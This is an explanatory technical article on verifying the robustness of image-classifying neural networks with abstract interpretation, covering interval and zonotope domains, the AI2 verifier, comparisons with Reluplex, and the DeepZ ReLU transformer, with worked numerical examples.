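# Certifying convolutional neural networks against adversarial perturbations with abstract transformers: DeepZ and related verifiers

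## The certification problem and the simplest abstract transformer, the interval

Neural network verification proves mathematical statements about what a trained network can output. The most studied statement is that no small change to a given image will alter the label an image classifier gives it. One family of verifiers proves this by abstract interpretation, a method that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing ordinary computer programs. The verifier takes a geometric shape that contains all the altered images, pushes it through the network layer by layer, and examines the resulting shape. The rule that carries a shape through a layer is called an abstract transformer. Researchers have built such verifiers for neural networks mainly since 2018, and the verifiers can handle increasingly large networks. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract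 Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, ran one of these analyses on an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons.

### Adversarial examples and local robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Christian Szegedy and colleagues with the first systematic account of such examples. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet recognised and moved its pixel values up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. A person sees no difference, but the network's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", as reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

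Tiny changes to pixels can matter because a network adds up many of them. Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, and an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε. The attacker can increase the sum the most by raising each pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowering each pixel with a negative weight by ε. If the weights have average magnitude m, the sum grows by ε·m·n. For an image of 784 pixels, with ε = 0.1 and m = 0.05, the increase is 3.92.

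The attacker's options form the perturbation set. For an original image x⁰ it is usually

X = { x : |xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i },

which mathematicians call the L∞ ball of radius ε, since the L∞ norm of a vector is its largest absolute entry. Despite the name it is a box: each pixel has its own interval of width 2ε, and the pixels may move independently. Cutting the intervals off at the darkest and brightest legal values leaves a smaller box.

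A classifier maps an image x to a vector f(x) of scores, one per class, and its label is the class with the highest score. The network is locally robust at x⁰, whose correct class is y, if f_y(x) > f_j(x) for every image x in X and every other class j. This property is local because it covers only the surroundings of one image, and it does not show that the network performs well elsewhere. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) notes that a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust but has very low accuracy.

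An attack can show that a network is not locally robust by finding a misclassified image, but a failed attack does not prove that the network is robust. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error, and moves the image back into the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a small convolutional network and an image of an eight. PGD with 200 steps and 10 random restarts found no misclassified image at ε = 0.1, but an exhaustive search found one within the same ε that the network classified as a two.

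Testing every possible image is also infeasible. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the verifier DeepPoly, gives a count for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Even if every pixel could take only two values, there would be 2^784 images, or about 10^236. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018), a paper on the first verifier of this kind to handle convolutional networks, considers an attacker who may brighten only the 84 brightest pixels of one digit. With 64-bit numbers, this attacker can produce more than 10^1154 images.

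### The layers of a convolutional network

The networks that these verifiers handle are built from four operations. A fully connected layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of learned weights W and adds a vector of learned constants b, called the bias. The result, Wx + b, is an affine function of x. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, follows most affine layers and replaces every negative value with zero, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Without ReLU between them, two affine layers could compute nothing that a single affine layer could not. Max pooling divides an image into small blocks and keeps only the largest value in each, so a block with the values 0, 1, 2 and −4 becomes a single 2.

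The fourth operation, convolution, slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them, sums the products and adds a bias. Gehr and colleagues work through an example with a 4×4 image, a bias of 1 and a 2×2 filter that has 1 and 0 in its top row and −1 and 2 in its bottom row. The top-left block of the image has 0 and 4 in its top row and −1 and 0 in its bottom row, so the first output is 1·0 + 0·4 + (−1)·(−1) + 2·0 + 1 = 2. The filter fits in three positions across and three down, so there are nine outputs.

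A convolution is therefore also an affine function, with a matrix of a special form. If we write the 16 pixels as one column, row by row, and the nine outputs as another, the matrix between them has nine rows and 16 columns. Its first row holds the four filter weights in columns 1, 2, 5 and 6, which correspond to the top-left block of pixels, and zeros everywhere else. The second row holds the same weights in columns 2, 3, 6 and 7, because the filter has moved one pixel to the right. The ninth row holds them in columns 11, 12, 15 and 16. Of the 144 entries, 108 are zero whatever the filter, and the other 36 repeat the four weights.

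On real images, a much larger share of the matrix is zero. A 3×3 filter on a 28×28 digit gives 676 outputs, so the matrix has 529,984 entries, of which at most 6,084 are nonzero. Software doesn't need to write out the full matrix. The framework of Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, for instance, stores the shared filter weights compactly. The matrix is still very convenient for the theory, because any rule that works for Wx + b works for both fully connected and convolutional layers.

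### Shapes, transformers and soundness

An abstract domain is a family of shapes, such as boxes, that a computer can store with a manageable list of numbers. The concretization of a stored shape a, written γ(a), is the set of points it represents. For the box "x₁ between 0 and 2, x₂ between 1 and 3", the concretization is the infinite set of points in that square.

Now let f be one layer, and write f(S) for the set of outputs it produces from all the inputs in a set S. An abstract transformer f# for this layer takes a shape and returns a shape. It is sound if

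f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)) for every shape a,

that is, if the returned shape contains every output that the layer can produce from the points of the first shape. It may contain other points too. Those spurious points are the price of using shapes simple enough to store.

Sound transformers compose, which makes the method practical for deep networks. Suppose a second layer g follows f. Soundness of f# puts every output of f inside γ(f#(a)). Applying g to a larger set can't remove any outputs, so every output of the two layers together lies in g(γ(f#(a))), and soundness of g# puts that set inside γ(g#(f#(a))). The same step extends to any number of layers, so the designer of a verifier only has to prove soundness once for each kind of layer. To certify an image, the verifier encloses the perturbation set in a shape, applies the transformers in order, and checks that the correct class has the highest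 score at every point of the final shape. If so, no perturbation in the set can change the label. This argument assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding errors must be handled separately.

The check may fail because of a spurious point. Gehr and colleagues give a small example with four inputs, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and the function that sends (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁ − x₂, x₂). The property to prove is that the first output never falls below −2, which is true because the four inputs give −1, 1, −1 and 2. But the smallest box around the inputs also contains (0, 3), whose first output is −3, so a verifier that works with boxes cannot prove the property even though no input violates it. A verifier that uses more precise shapes around the same four points can prove it.

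A verifier that can end without an answer in this way is incomplete. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or produces a counterexample. Some complete methods do this by working through the finitely many combinations of ReLUs being on or off, instead of through individual images. This can still take a very long time. For networks with ReLU layers, as Singh, Laurel and colleagues note, the robustness question is decidable but NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. (In a separate sense of the word, theorists call a *domain* complete for an operation if its shapes can capture the operation exactly.) Abstract interpretation gives up completeness for speed but keeps soundness, so a "proved" from such a verifier is as strong as one from a complete verifier. An "unknown" is not evidence of an attack.

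### The interval transformer

The simplest useful domain is the interval, or box, domain. It stores a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron, but no relations between neurons. Equivalently, it can store the centre c = (l + u)/2 and the radius r = (u − l)/2. For an L∞ perturbation set, the centre is the original image and every radius is ε, so the initial box represents the set exactly.

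For an affine layer Wx + b, Gowal and colleagues use the rule

new centre = Wc + b, new radius = |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The reason is short. Write an input in the box as c + d, where no entry dⱼ is larger than rⱼ in absolute value. Output i is then its value at the centre plus the sum of the terms Wᵢⱼdⱼ. Each term lies between −|Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ and |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ, so the sum lies within the new radius of zero, and it reaches the limit when every dⱼ has full size and the sign of its weight. This is Goodfellow's perturbation again. The radius that the rule gives to a neuron in the first affine layer is exactly the largest shift that an attacker can cause in that neuron.

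A larger input to ReLU never gives a smaller output, so the interval [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Max pooling has the same property, so the output interval for a block runs from its largest lower bound to its largest upper bound.

In the 2×2 convolution above, let every pixel move by up to 0.1. The absolute values of the filter weights add up to 4, so each of the nine outputs has an interval of radius 0.4 before the ReLU. The first row of outputs for the original image is 2, 7 and −2, which gives the intervals [1.6, 2.4], [6.6, 7.4] and [−2.4, −1.6]. ReLU leaves the first two unchanged and maps the third to [0, 0]. The last output in the second row is 0 for the original image, so its interval is [−0.4, 0.4]. This neuron is unstable because its interval contains both negative and positive values, and ReLU maps the interval to [0, 0.4].

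Interval analysis takes little computation. An affine layer needs two matrix multiplications, one for the centre and one for the radius, and Gowal and colleagues estimate that the whole analysis takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Many verifiers run it first and use their slower analyses only on the images where it fails.

Boxes are imprecise because they don't capture dependencies between neurons. The first two outputs of the convolution both depend on the pixel in the second row and second column, with weights 2 and −1 respectively, so brightening that pixel raises the first output and lowers the second. The interval for each output is exact, but the box they form includes the corner (2.4, 7.4), where both outputs are at their maximum. No image in the perturbation set reaches that corner, because the second output can be at most 7.2 when the first is 2.4.

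The analysis of later layers then treats the impossible corner as reachable. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the extreme example of a network that computes −x in one step and adds x to it in the next. The output is always 0. But if x lies in [−1, 1], so does −x, and the interval rule for addition returns [−2, 2], as though the two numbers could vary independently. Composing the two transformers gives this loose bound even though each is the best possible for its own step.

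When two affine steps are adjacent, one remedy is to multiply their matrices before computing the bounds. In Albarghouthi's network, the two steps merge into multiplication by 0, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0. Merging never loosens the bounds, because each entry of |W₂W₁| is at most the corresponding entry of |W₂||W₁|. ReLU layers prevent merging in the interior of a network, but affine steps after the last ReLU can still be merged.

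### A two-pixel network

Singh, Gehr and colleagues explain DeepPoly on a network small enough to analyse by hand, which is equally useful for comparing other domains. The image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the perturbation set contains every image with both pixels in [−1, 1]. Two variables represent each neuron, one for its affine step and one for its ReLU. The outputs are x₁₁, the score of class 1, and x₁₂, the score of class 2. The verifier must prove that x₁₁ > x₁₂ for every image in the set. Applying the interval rules step by step gives the bounds below, shown next to each variable's true range.

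| Variable | Computation | Interval | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | x₁ + x₂ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x₄ | x₁ − x₂ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x₅ | max(0, x₃) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x₆ | max(0, x₄) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x₇ | x₅ + x₆ | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x₈ | x₅ − x₆ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x₉ | max(0, x₇) | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| x₁₀ | max(0, x₈) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x₁₁ | x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 | [1, 7] | [1, 5] |
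| x₁₂ | x₁₀ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |

The first excess appears at x₇. For x₇ to reach 4, x₅ and x₆ would both have to be 2, which requires x₁ + x₂ = 2 and x₁ − x₂ = 2. The only solution is x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, which is outside the perturbation set. The excess passes through the ReLU into x₉ and then into x₁₁.

The final intervals overlap. As far as they show, x₁₁ could be 1 while x₁₂ is 2, and the verifier cannot certify the image. Better bounds on the separate scores would not help either, because the true ranges, [1, 5] and [0, 2], overlap too. What the verifier needs is a bound on the difference. Both scores contain x₁₀, so it cancels:

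x₁₁ − x₁₂ = (x₉ + x₁₀ + 1) − x₁₀ = x₉ + 1.

If the verifier treats this expression as the network's last layer, the interval [0, 4] for x₉ gives [1, 5] for the difference. The lower bound is positive, which proves the claim. Subtracting the two scores' intervals instead gives [−1, 7], because it allows x₁₀ to be 0 in one score and 2 in the other.

Verifiers commonly bound the differences between scores, because a label depends only on the order of the scores, and the scores of one network tend to rise and fall together since they are computed from the same neurons. For a classifier with ten classes, the verifier forms nine differences, the correct score minus each of the others, and certifies the image if all nine lower bounds are positive. The subtraction is affine and comes directly after the final affine layer, so the two can be merged. If that layer computes Wz + b, and the vector v has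 1 at the correct class, −1 at a rival and 0 elsewhere, the difference is (vᵀW)z + vᵀb, and the verifier applies the interval rule once to this single row. Gowal and colleagues call this merging "eliding the last layer".

Subtracting the scores before bounding them can change the verdict on other networks as well. In their 2025 monograph, Singh, Laurel and colleagues run the box domain on a similar two-input network, get [0.6, 2.3] for the correct score and [−1.3, 1.6] for the other, and report a failure. The scores are x₅ + x₆ + 0.5 and 2x₅ − x₆ − 1, with x₅ in [0.1, 1.3] and x₆ in [0, 0.5]. Their difference is −x₅ + 2x₆ + 1.5, which is at least 0.2, so boxes are precise enough to prove the property if the verifier subtracts first.

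Merging the last two steps does not remove the overapproximation introduced by earlier steps. In the two-pixel network, the true difference ranges from 1 to 3, but interval analysis gives 1 to 5. The proof still succeeds because it uses only the lower bound, which happens to be exact. If it had required x₉ to stay below 3, interval analysis would have failed, even though x₉ never exceeds 2. Proving that x₉ stays below 3 requires a domain that tracks how x₅ and x₆ depend on the same two pixels.

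## AI2: boxes and zonotopes with general-purpose transformers

Zonotopes are shapes that can track this kind of dependence. Gehr and colleagues used them in AI2 ("Abstract Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence"), their 2018 verifier for convolutional networks. AI2 works with any domain that supports a few standard operations, so they could run the same analysis with boxes and with zonotopes and compare the results. Because AI2 has no rules made specially for zonotopes, its analysis of ReLU and max pooling layers is slow and loses precision.

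### Zonotopes

A zonotope expresses each neuron through unknowns called noise symbols, written ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each of which can take any value between −1 and 1. (The subscript distinguishes them from the radius ε of the perturbation set.) The definition is

z(ε) = Mε + b,

where ε is the vector of all the noise symbols, b holds the centre value of each neuron, and row i of the matrix M holds the weights of the noise symbols in neuron i. The zonotope is the set of all points that z(ε) reaches as the noise symbols vary. To find the largest value of neuron i, set each noise symbol to 1 or −1 to match the sign of its weight. The result is bᵢ plus the sum of the absolute values in row i. Subtracting that sum from bᵢ gives the smallest value.

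Goubault and Putot (2009), in *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions*, describe each noise symbol as one independent component of the total uncertainty. Two neurons that share a noise symbol depend on each other. In an L∞ perturbation set, each pixel gets its own noise symbol, with the radius as its weight. For the convolution in the previous section, with a radius of 0.1, the first two outputs before the ReLU are

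2 + 0.1ε₁ − 0.1ε₅ + 0.2ε₆ and 7 + 0.1ε₂ − 0.1ε₆ + 0.2ε₇.

The symbol ε₆ belongs to the pixel that both outputs depend on, and it appears in them with opposite signs. The zonotope therefore excludes the impossible corner (2.4, 7.4), which the box includes.

Affine layers are exact on zonotopes. If a layer multiplies by W and adds a bias c, then

W(Mε + b) + c = (WM)ε + (Wb + c).

The right-hand side is again a zonotope with the same noise symbols, and it contains exactly the points that the layer can produce. Researchers still use this rule unchanged, for instance in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026). The rule also removes the error in Albarghouthi's network that adds x to −x. With x = ε₁, the sum is ε₁ − ε₁ = 0, whereas intervals gave [−2, 2]. The zonotope rule takes more computation than the interval rule because M has one column per noise symbol. For an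 image with 784 pixels, the first affine layer takes 785 matrix-vector products, compared with two for the interval rule.

Gehr and colleagues compare three domains on the four points from the previous section, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them contains nine points with integer coordinates. Their zonotope is

(1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃),

a hexagon that contains seven. It leaves out the box's corners (0, 3) and (2, 1), because the second coordinate minus the first is 1 − 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₃, which always lies between 0 and 2. The third domain consists of convex polyhedra, which can have any flat faces. The smallest polyhedron around the points is a quadrilateral with the four points as its corners, and it contains only one further integer point, (1, 2). The zonotope has to contain (0, 2) and (2, 3) as well, because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre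 and these are the mirror images of (2, 2) and (0, 1).

These differences determine whether a proof succeeds. The box was too loose to prove that 2x₁ − x₂ never falls below −2. On the zonotope, the expression becomes 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃, whose minimum of −2 is just enough for the proof. The polyhedron gives the true minimum, −1. But polyhedra require too much computation for networks of useful size. Gehr and colleagues found that the analysis took several days even on their smallest networks.

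### Splitting a network into affine cases

ReLU and max pooling are not affine, but each is affine once we know which inputs are positive or which input is the largest. AI2 therefore treats the network as a conditional affine transformation, which is either an affine function, a list of cases that each pair a condition with a function, or a composition of simpler conditional affine transformations. A condition can compare a value with zero or with another value. The ReLU of neuron i leaves the vector unchanged if xᵢ ≥ 0 and sets entry i to zero if xᵢ < 0. A layer with n ReLUs is a composition of n such functions, one per neuron.

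To analyse these functions, Gehr and colleagues require four things of an abstract domain:

- an affine transformer;
- an element that represents the empty set;
- a meet, written ⊓, which encloses the part of a shape that satisfies a condition;
- a join, written ⊔, which encloses the union of two shapes.

For a function with cases E₁ to E_k and corresponding functions f₁ to f_k, AI2 computes

f#(a) = f₁#(a ⊓ E₁) ⊔ … ⊔ f_k#(a ⊓ E_k).

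AI2 cuts the shape into one piece per case, transforms each piece, and encloses the results in a single shape, their join. This is sound because every input satisfies the condition for at least one case and so lies in that case's piece. Its output then lies in the transformed piece, which the join contains. The argument works for any domain with sound operations, so AI2 could take its boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra from Apron, an existing library for program analysis.

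With boxes, the procedure reproduces the interval rule. If a neuron ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the negative piece becomes 0, the positive piece stays [0, u], and their join is [0, u]. If the neuron is stable, meaning it never changes sign over the perturbation set, one piece is empty and the join returns the other, so the procedure loses precision only at unstable neurons.

### One zonotope through a ReLU

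In their worked example, Gehr and colleagues pass the zonotope around the four points, now called z₀, through the affine function (2x₁ − x₂, x₂) and then apply a ReLU to each coordinate. The table shows the ReLU on the first coordinate.

| Zonotope | Step | Result | First coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₀ | input | (1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃) | [0, 2] |
| z₁ | affine function | (0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃, 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃) | [−2, 2] |
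| z₂ | meet of z₁ with x₁ ≥ 0 | z₁ with ε₂ in [0, 1] | [−1, 2] |
| z₃ | meet of z₁ with x₁ < 0 | z₁ with ε₂ in [−1, 0] | [−2, 1] |
| z₄ | positive case: no change | z₂ | [−1, 2] |
| z₅ | negative case: x₁ becomes 0 | (0, 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃) | [0, 0] |
| z₆ | join of z₄ and z₅ | z₄ | [−1, 2] |

The meets are not exact. The part of z₁ with x₁ ≥ 0 is a pentagon with corners (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3) and (0, 3). A pentagon cannot be symmetric about a centre, so no zonotope matches it. The zonotope z₂ covers the pentagon and a triangle to its left with a corner at (−1, 2).

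Limiting ε₂ to [0, 1] is sound because z₂ still contains every point of the pentagon. Some of these points come from a negative ε₂, but each also has at least one representation with ε₂ in [0, 1]. For example, ε₁ = 1, ε₂ = −0.5 and ε₃ = −1 give the point (0.5, 2), and so does setting ε₂ to 0.5 and the other two symbols to 0.

The join loses no precision here because z₅, the line segment from (0, 1) to (0, 3), lies inside z₄. The ReLU on the second coordinate has no effect because that coordinate is at least 1 everywhere.

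The property to prove is that the second score is at least as high as the first. On the final zonotope, the second score minus the first is 2 − ε₂ + ε₃, with ε₂ in [0, 1] and ε₃ in [−1, 1]. Its minimum is 0, so the proof succeeds. The proof fails with boxes, because the first score lies in [0, 3] and the second in [1, 3], so the difference could be as low as −2.

However, the box excludes negative values of the first score, which a ReLU cannot output, while the zonotope contains points where that score is −1. After a ReLU, a zonotope can therefore be less precise than a box for some properties. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) uses this example as the starting point for a probabilistic version of the analysis.

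### Max pooling and the cost of meets and joins

AI2 treats max pooling in the same way, with more cases. It first uses an affine step to place the values of each block next to each other. A 2×2 block then has four cases, one for each position where the largest value could be. In each case, AI2 meets the shape with three conditions, which state that the chosen value is at least as large as each of the others. An affine function then drops the other three values, and AI2 joins the four results. It repeats this block by block.

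AI2 processes a layer's ReLUs one after another, and each unstable neuron requires two meets and a join on a shape that describes the whole layer. This can take many operations, because the first convolutional layer of the MNIST network that Gehr and colleagues tested has eight 3×3 filters, which give 26 × 26 × 8 = 5,408 ReLUs.

Each meet can also lose precision. For this operation, Gehr and colleagues cite *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* (Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot, 2010), which applies a condition by narrowing the ranges of the noise symbols. In one of its examples, x = 5 + 5ε₁, so x lies between 0 and 10, and the program computes y = x² − x. The analysis approximates y by 32.5 + 45ε₁ + 12.5ε₂. If y ≤ 0, then 45ε₁ can be at most −20, so ε₁ is at most −0.444 and x is at most about 2.8, whereas the true limit is 1. If y ≥ 0, the narrowing gives no new information.

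Joins are also difficult because there is often no single best zonotope containing two others. For a neuron whose input x ranges over [−1, 1], the graph of the ReLU consists of two line segments, from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and from there to (1, 1). The parallelogram with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) contains both segments, and so does the one with corners (−1, −0.5), (1, 0.5), (1, 1) and (−1, 0). Both have area 1, and neither contains the other. Goubault and Putot show that, in general, their domain has minimal enclosures but no least one.

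A smaller zonotope can also lead to looser bounds later in the analysis. Goubault and Putot consider a program that returns x + 1 if x is at least 0 and x − 1 otherwise, for x between −1 and 1. One join writes the result as x + η, where η is a new noise symbol. Another gives a geometrically smaller zonotope but replaces the noise symbol of x with new ones. If the program later subtracts x from the result, the first join gives [−1, 1], while the second gives [−3, 3] because its result no longer shares a noise symbol with x. The next affine layer in a network combines neurons in the same way, so a join that discards shared noise symbols makes later bounds looser. A join that keeps them also adds new symbols, which makes every later step require more computation.

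Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced DeepZ in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. They called AI2's ReLU transformer "slow and imprecise" and replaced it with one designed for zonotopes.

AI2's own remedy is to postpone joins. Instead of a single zonotope, it can keep a set of up to N zonotopes that represents their union, so a join just puts the pieces into the same set. For the single ReLU above, a set of two zonotopes, one per line segment, represents the graph exactly. Without a limit, the set could double at every unstable neuron, and ten such neurons could produce 1,024 pieces. When the set grows beyond N, AI2 merges the two zonotopes whose bounding boxes have the closest centres into a single zonotope, and repeats this until at most N remain. Gehr and colleagues call this domain ZonotopeN, so Zonotope64 keeps up to 64 pieces.

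### Boxes against zonotopes in the 2018 experiments

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each dataset they trained a convolutional network modelled on LeNet, an early digit recogniser. Each network has two pairs of convolutional layers, each pair followed by a max pooling layer, and then three fully connected layers. The CIFAR-10 network has about 53,000 neurons, and the MNIST network has about 14,000, judging by its layer sizes. They also trained seven fully connected networks per dataset, ranging from 3 layers of 20 neurons each (3×20) to 9 layers of 200 (9×200).

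The perturbations were changes in brightness. For a bound δ, the attacker may brighten any pixel whose value is already at least 1 − δ, up to the maximum of 1, but cannot change the others. With δ = 0.2 and three pixels at 0.6, 0.85 and 0.9, the 0.6 pixel stays fixed while the other two can rise independently to 1. This attacker is much weaker than an L∞ attacker with ε = δ, who can change every pixel by up to δ in either direction. A certificate for the L∞ ball therefore also covers the brightened images, but the reverse does not hold.

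For each dataset, the authors chose 10 images and six values of δ: 0.001, 0.005, 0.025, 0.045, 0.065 and 0.085. This gave 60 properties to prove per network.

On both convolutional networks, AI2 proved every property at the smallest bound and at least one at the largest. On the MNIST network, boxes proved none of the properties at bounds of 0.025 and above, while zonotopes proved 80% of them at both 0.025 and 0.045. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the two domains proved the same properties at 0.065 and 0.085. Each analysis finished within 1.5 minutes on the MNIST network and within an hour on the CIFAR-10 network.

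On the 9×200 fully connected networks, the totals over all six bounds were as follows.

| Network | Properties | Proved with boxes | Proved with zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 9×200 | 60 | 11 | 43 |
| CIFAR-10 9×200 | 60 | 25 | 35 |

At any one bound, each percentage is based on only ten images, so 80% means eight images. If the ten were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 44% to 97% for eight out of ten, and 0% to about 31% for the boxes' zero out of ten. The advantage of zonotopes on the MNIST network is therefore unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. The 60 properties per network are also not independent, because they reuse the same ten images and a network that is robust at one bound is robust at every smaller one.

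Sets of zonotopes proved still more properties. On the 9×200 MNIST network, Gehr and colleagues report that Zonotope64 proved more than single zonotopes at all four bounds where single zonotopes had missed any property. (Elsewhere, the paper lists a total of 45 out of 60 for Zonotope64 on this network, although gains at four bounds would require at least 47.) On the MNIST fully connected networks, single zonotopes took less than 10 seconds per property on average, and even the larger sets finished within a few minutes.

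### Comparison with the exact solver Reluplex

The leading complete verifier at the time was Reluplex (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which was built on the simplex method. Simplex searches for values that satisfy a system of linear equations and bounds. The verifier looks for an input that violates the property, and if none exists, the property holds. Affine layers can be written as linear equations, but ReLUs cannot. One could split each ReLU into its two cases and solve each combination separately, but a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations.

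Reluplex postpones splitting ReLUs into cases. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to be inconsistent with the ReLU function. It then repairs violated bounds and inconsistent ReLUs one at a time, and splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, two ReLUs that receive x and −x, and an output that equals the input when x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex checks whether the output can be between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every variable at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. To keep the output equation true, it also sets the first ReLU's output to 0.5. That ReLU's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, and the equations then force x to be 0.5 and the other ReLU's input to be −0.5. These values satisfy all the constraints, so Reluplex has found a solution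 without splitting.

Verifying real networks takes many splits. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks for an aircraft collision avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. One property concerned a distant and much slower aircraft. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the networks, with about 1.5 million splits and 110 hours of computing in total, and ran out of time on the other four.

Gehr and colleagues compared AI2 with Reluplex only on their fully connected MNIST networks, because Reluplex could not handle convolutional ones. Each system had one hour per property. On networks with up to 600 neurons, both proved roughly the same properties, and AI2 proved slightly more because Reluplex sometimes crashed. Zonotope64 proved 57 of the 60 properties on the 6×200 network and 45 on the 9×200 network, while Reluplex proved 3 and 0. Without a time limit, Reluplex often took more than 24 hours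 on properties that AI2 had already proved. Reluplex did disprove some properties of the 9×200 network by returning counterexamples, which AI2 cannot do.

*Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks by running it only on the fully connected layers at the end. It considers small changes to the values that enter those layers, not to the pixels. For one image of a six, Reluplex found no misclassification when each value could change by up to 0.2, but at 0.3 it found values that the network classified as a five. The tool then tries to construct an image that would produce such values, which can yield adversarial examples. However, the proof at 0.2 does not give a robustness radius for the image itself. That would also require a bound on how far the convolutional layers can move those values when the pixels change. AI2's transformers compute such a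 bound.

### Comparing defences

Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to compare three ways of training a network to resist the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the single-step attack that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used on the panda photograph. The GSS defence, named after those authors, adds a term based on FGSM to the training loss. Ensemble also uses attacks computed on other networks. MMSTV, named after Aleksander Madry and four co-authors, trains on images altered by PGD, the multi-step attack.

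The authors trained the MNIST convolutional network with each defence and kept the original network for comparison. For each network and each of 20 random images, they considered all images on the line segment of length δ that starts at the image and runs in the direction of the FGSM attack. A line segment is a zonotope with one noise symbol, so AI2 can represent it exactly. They then used binary search to find the largest δ that AI2 could certify.

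| Training | Average certified δ |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.026 |
| GSS | 0.031 |
| Ensemble | 0.042 |
| MMSTV | 0.209 |

MMSTV had the largest certified distance for all 20 images, so its lead does not depend on a few outliers. The differences between the other three are small for a sample of this size.

The certified distances cover far fewer images than an L∞ radius of the same size would. An FGSM attack moves along one line, and the certificate rules out misclassification only on that line. A multi-step attack can change direction after the first step and leave the line. The figures depend on AI2's precision as well as on the networks. If a defence produces a network with fewer unstable neurons, AI2 loses less precision and can certify a longer line, even if the true distance to the nearest misclassified image is the same.

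## DeepZ: how its transformers bound each layer

DeepZ keeps AI2's zonotopes and its exact rule for affine layers, but replaces the meets and joins at each ReLU with one formula. For a neuron with input x, Singh and colleagues enclose the graph of the ReLU over the whole range of x in a sloping strip. The output is then written as a multiple of x, plus a constant, plus one new noise symbol. Because x stays in the expression, the output remains linked to the pixels and to other neurons.

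### The ReLU transformer

DeepZ first computes the range [l, u] of x from its noise symbols. If l is positive, the output y equals x, and if u is zero or negative, y is 0. Both rules are exact, so only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation. The graph of y against x then consists of two line segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (u, u).

Take a strip between two parallel lines of slope λ, where λ lies between 0 and 1, and cut it off at x = l and x = u. The result is a parallelogram with two vertical sides. To be sound, it must contain both segments. The lower line can rise until it touches the graph at the origin, so its equation is y = λx. The upper line must not pass below either end of the graph, and the end that it touches depends on the slope:

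- If λ is at most u/(u − l), the upper line touches (u, u), and its equation is y = λx + (1 − λ)u. The vertical distance between the lines is (1 − λ)u, so the area is (1 − λ)u(u − l).
- If λ is at least u/(u − l), the upper line touches (l, 0), and its equation is y = λ(x − l). The vertical distance is −λl, so the area is λ(−l)(u − l).

The first area shrinks as λ increases and the second one grows, so both are smallest where the two families meet, at λ = u/(u − l). At this slope the upper line passes through both ends of the graph. The line halfway between the two edges is λx + μ, where μ is half the vertical distance, and a new noise symbol covers everything from one edge to the other:

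y = λx + μ + μ·ε_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

For x in [−1, 1], this gives the parallelogram with corners (−1, −0.5), (1, 0.5), (1, 1) and (−1, 0), one of the two candidates compared in the previous section.

The 2×2 convolution from the first section provides an example. Its last output in the second row is 0 for the original image and, with a radius of 0.1, has the expression

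x = 0.1ε₇ − 0.1ε₁₁ + 0.2ε₁₂,

which ranges over [−0.4, 0.4]. The formula gives λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, so the output of the ReLU is

y = 0.1 + 0.05ε₇ − 0.05ε₁₁ + 0.1ε₁₂ + 0.1ε₁₇.

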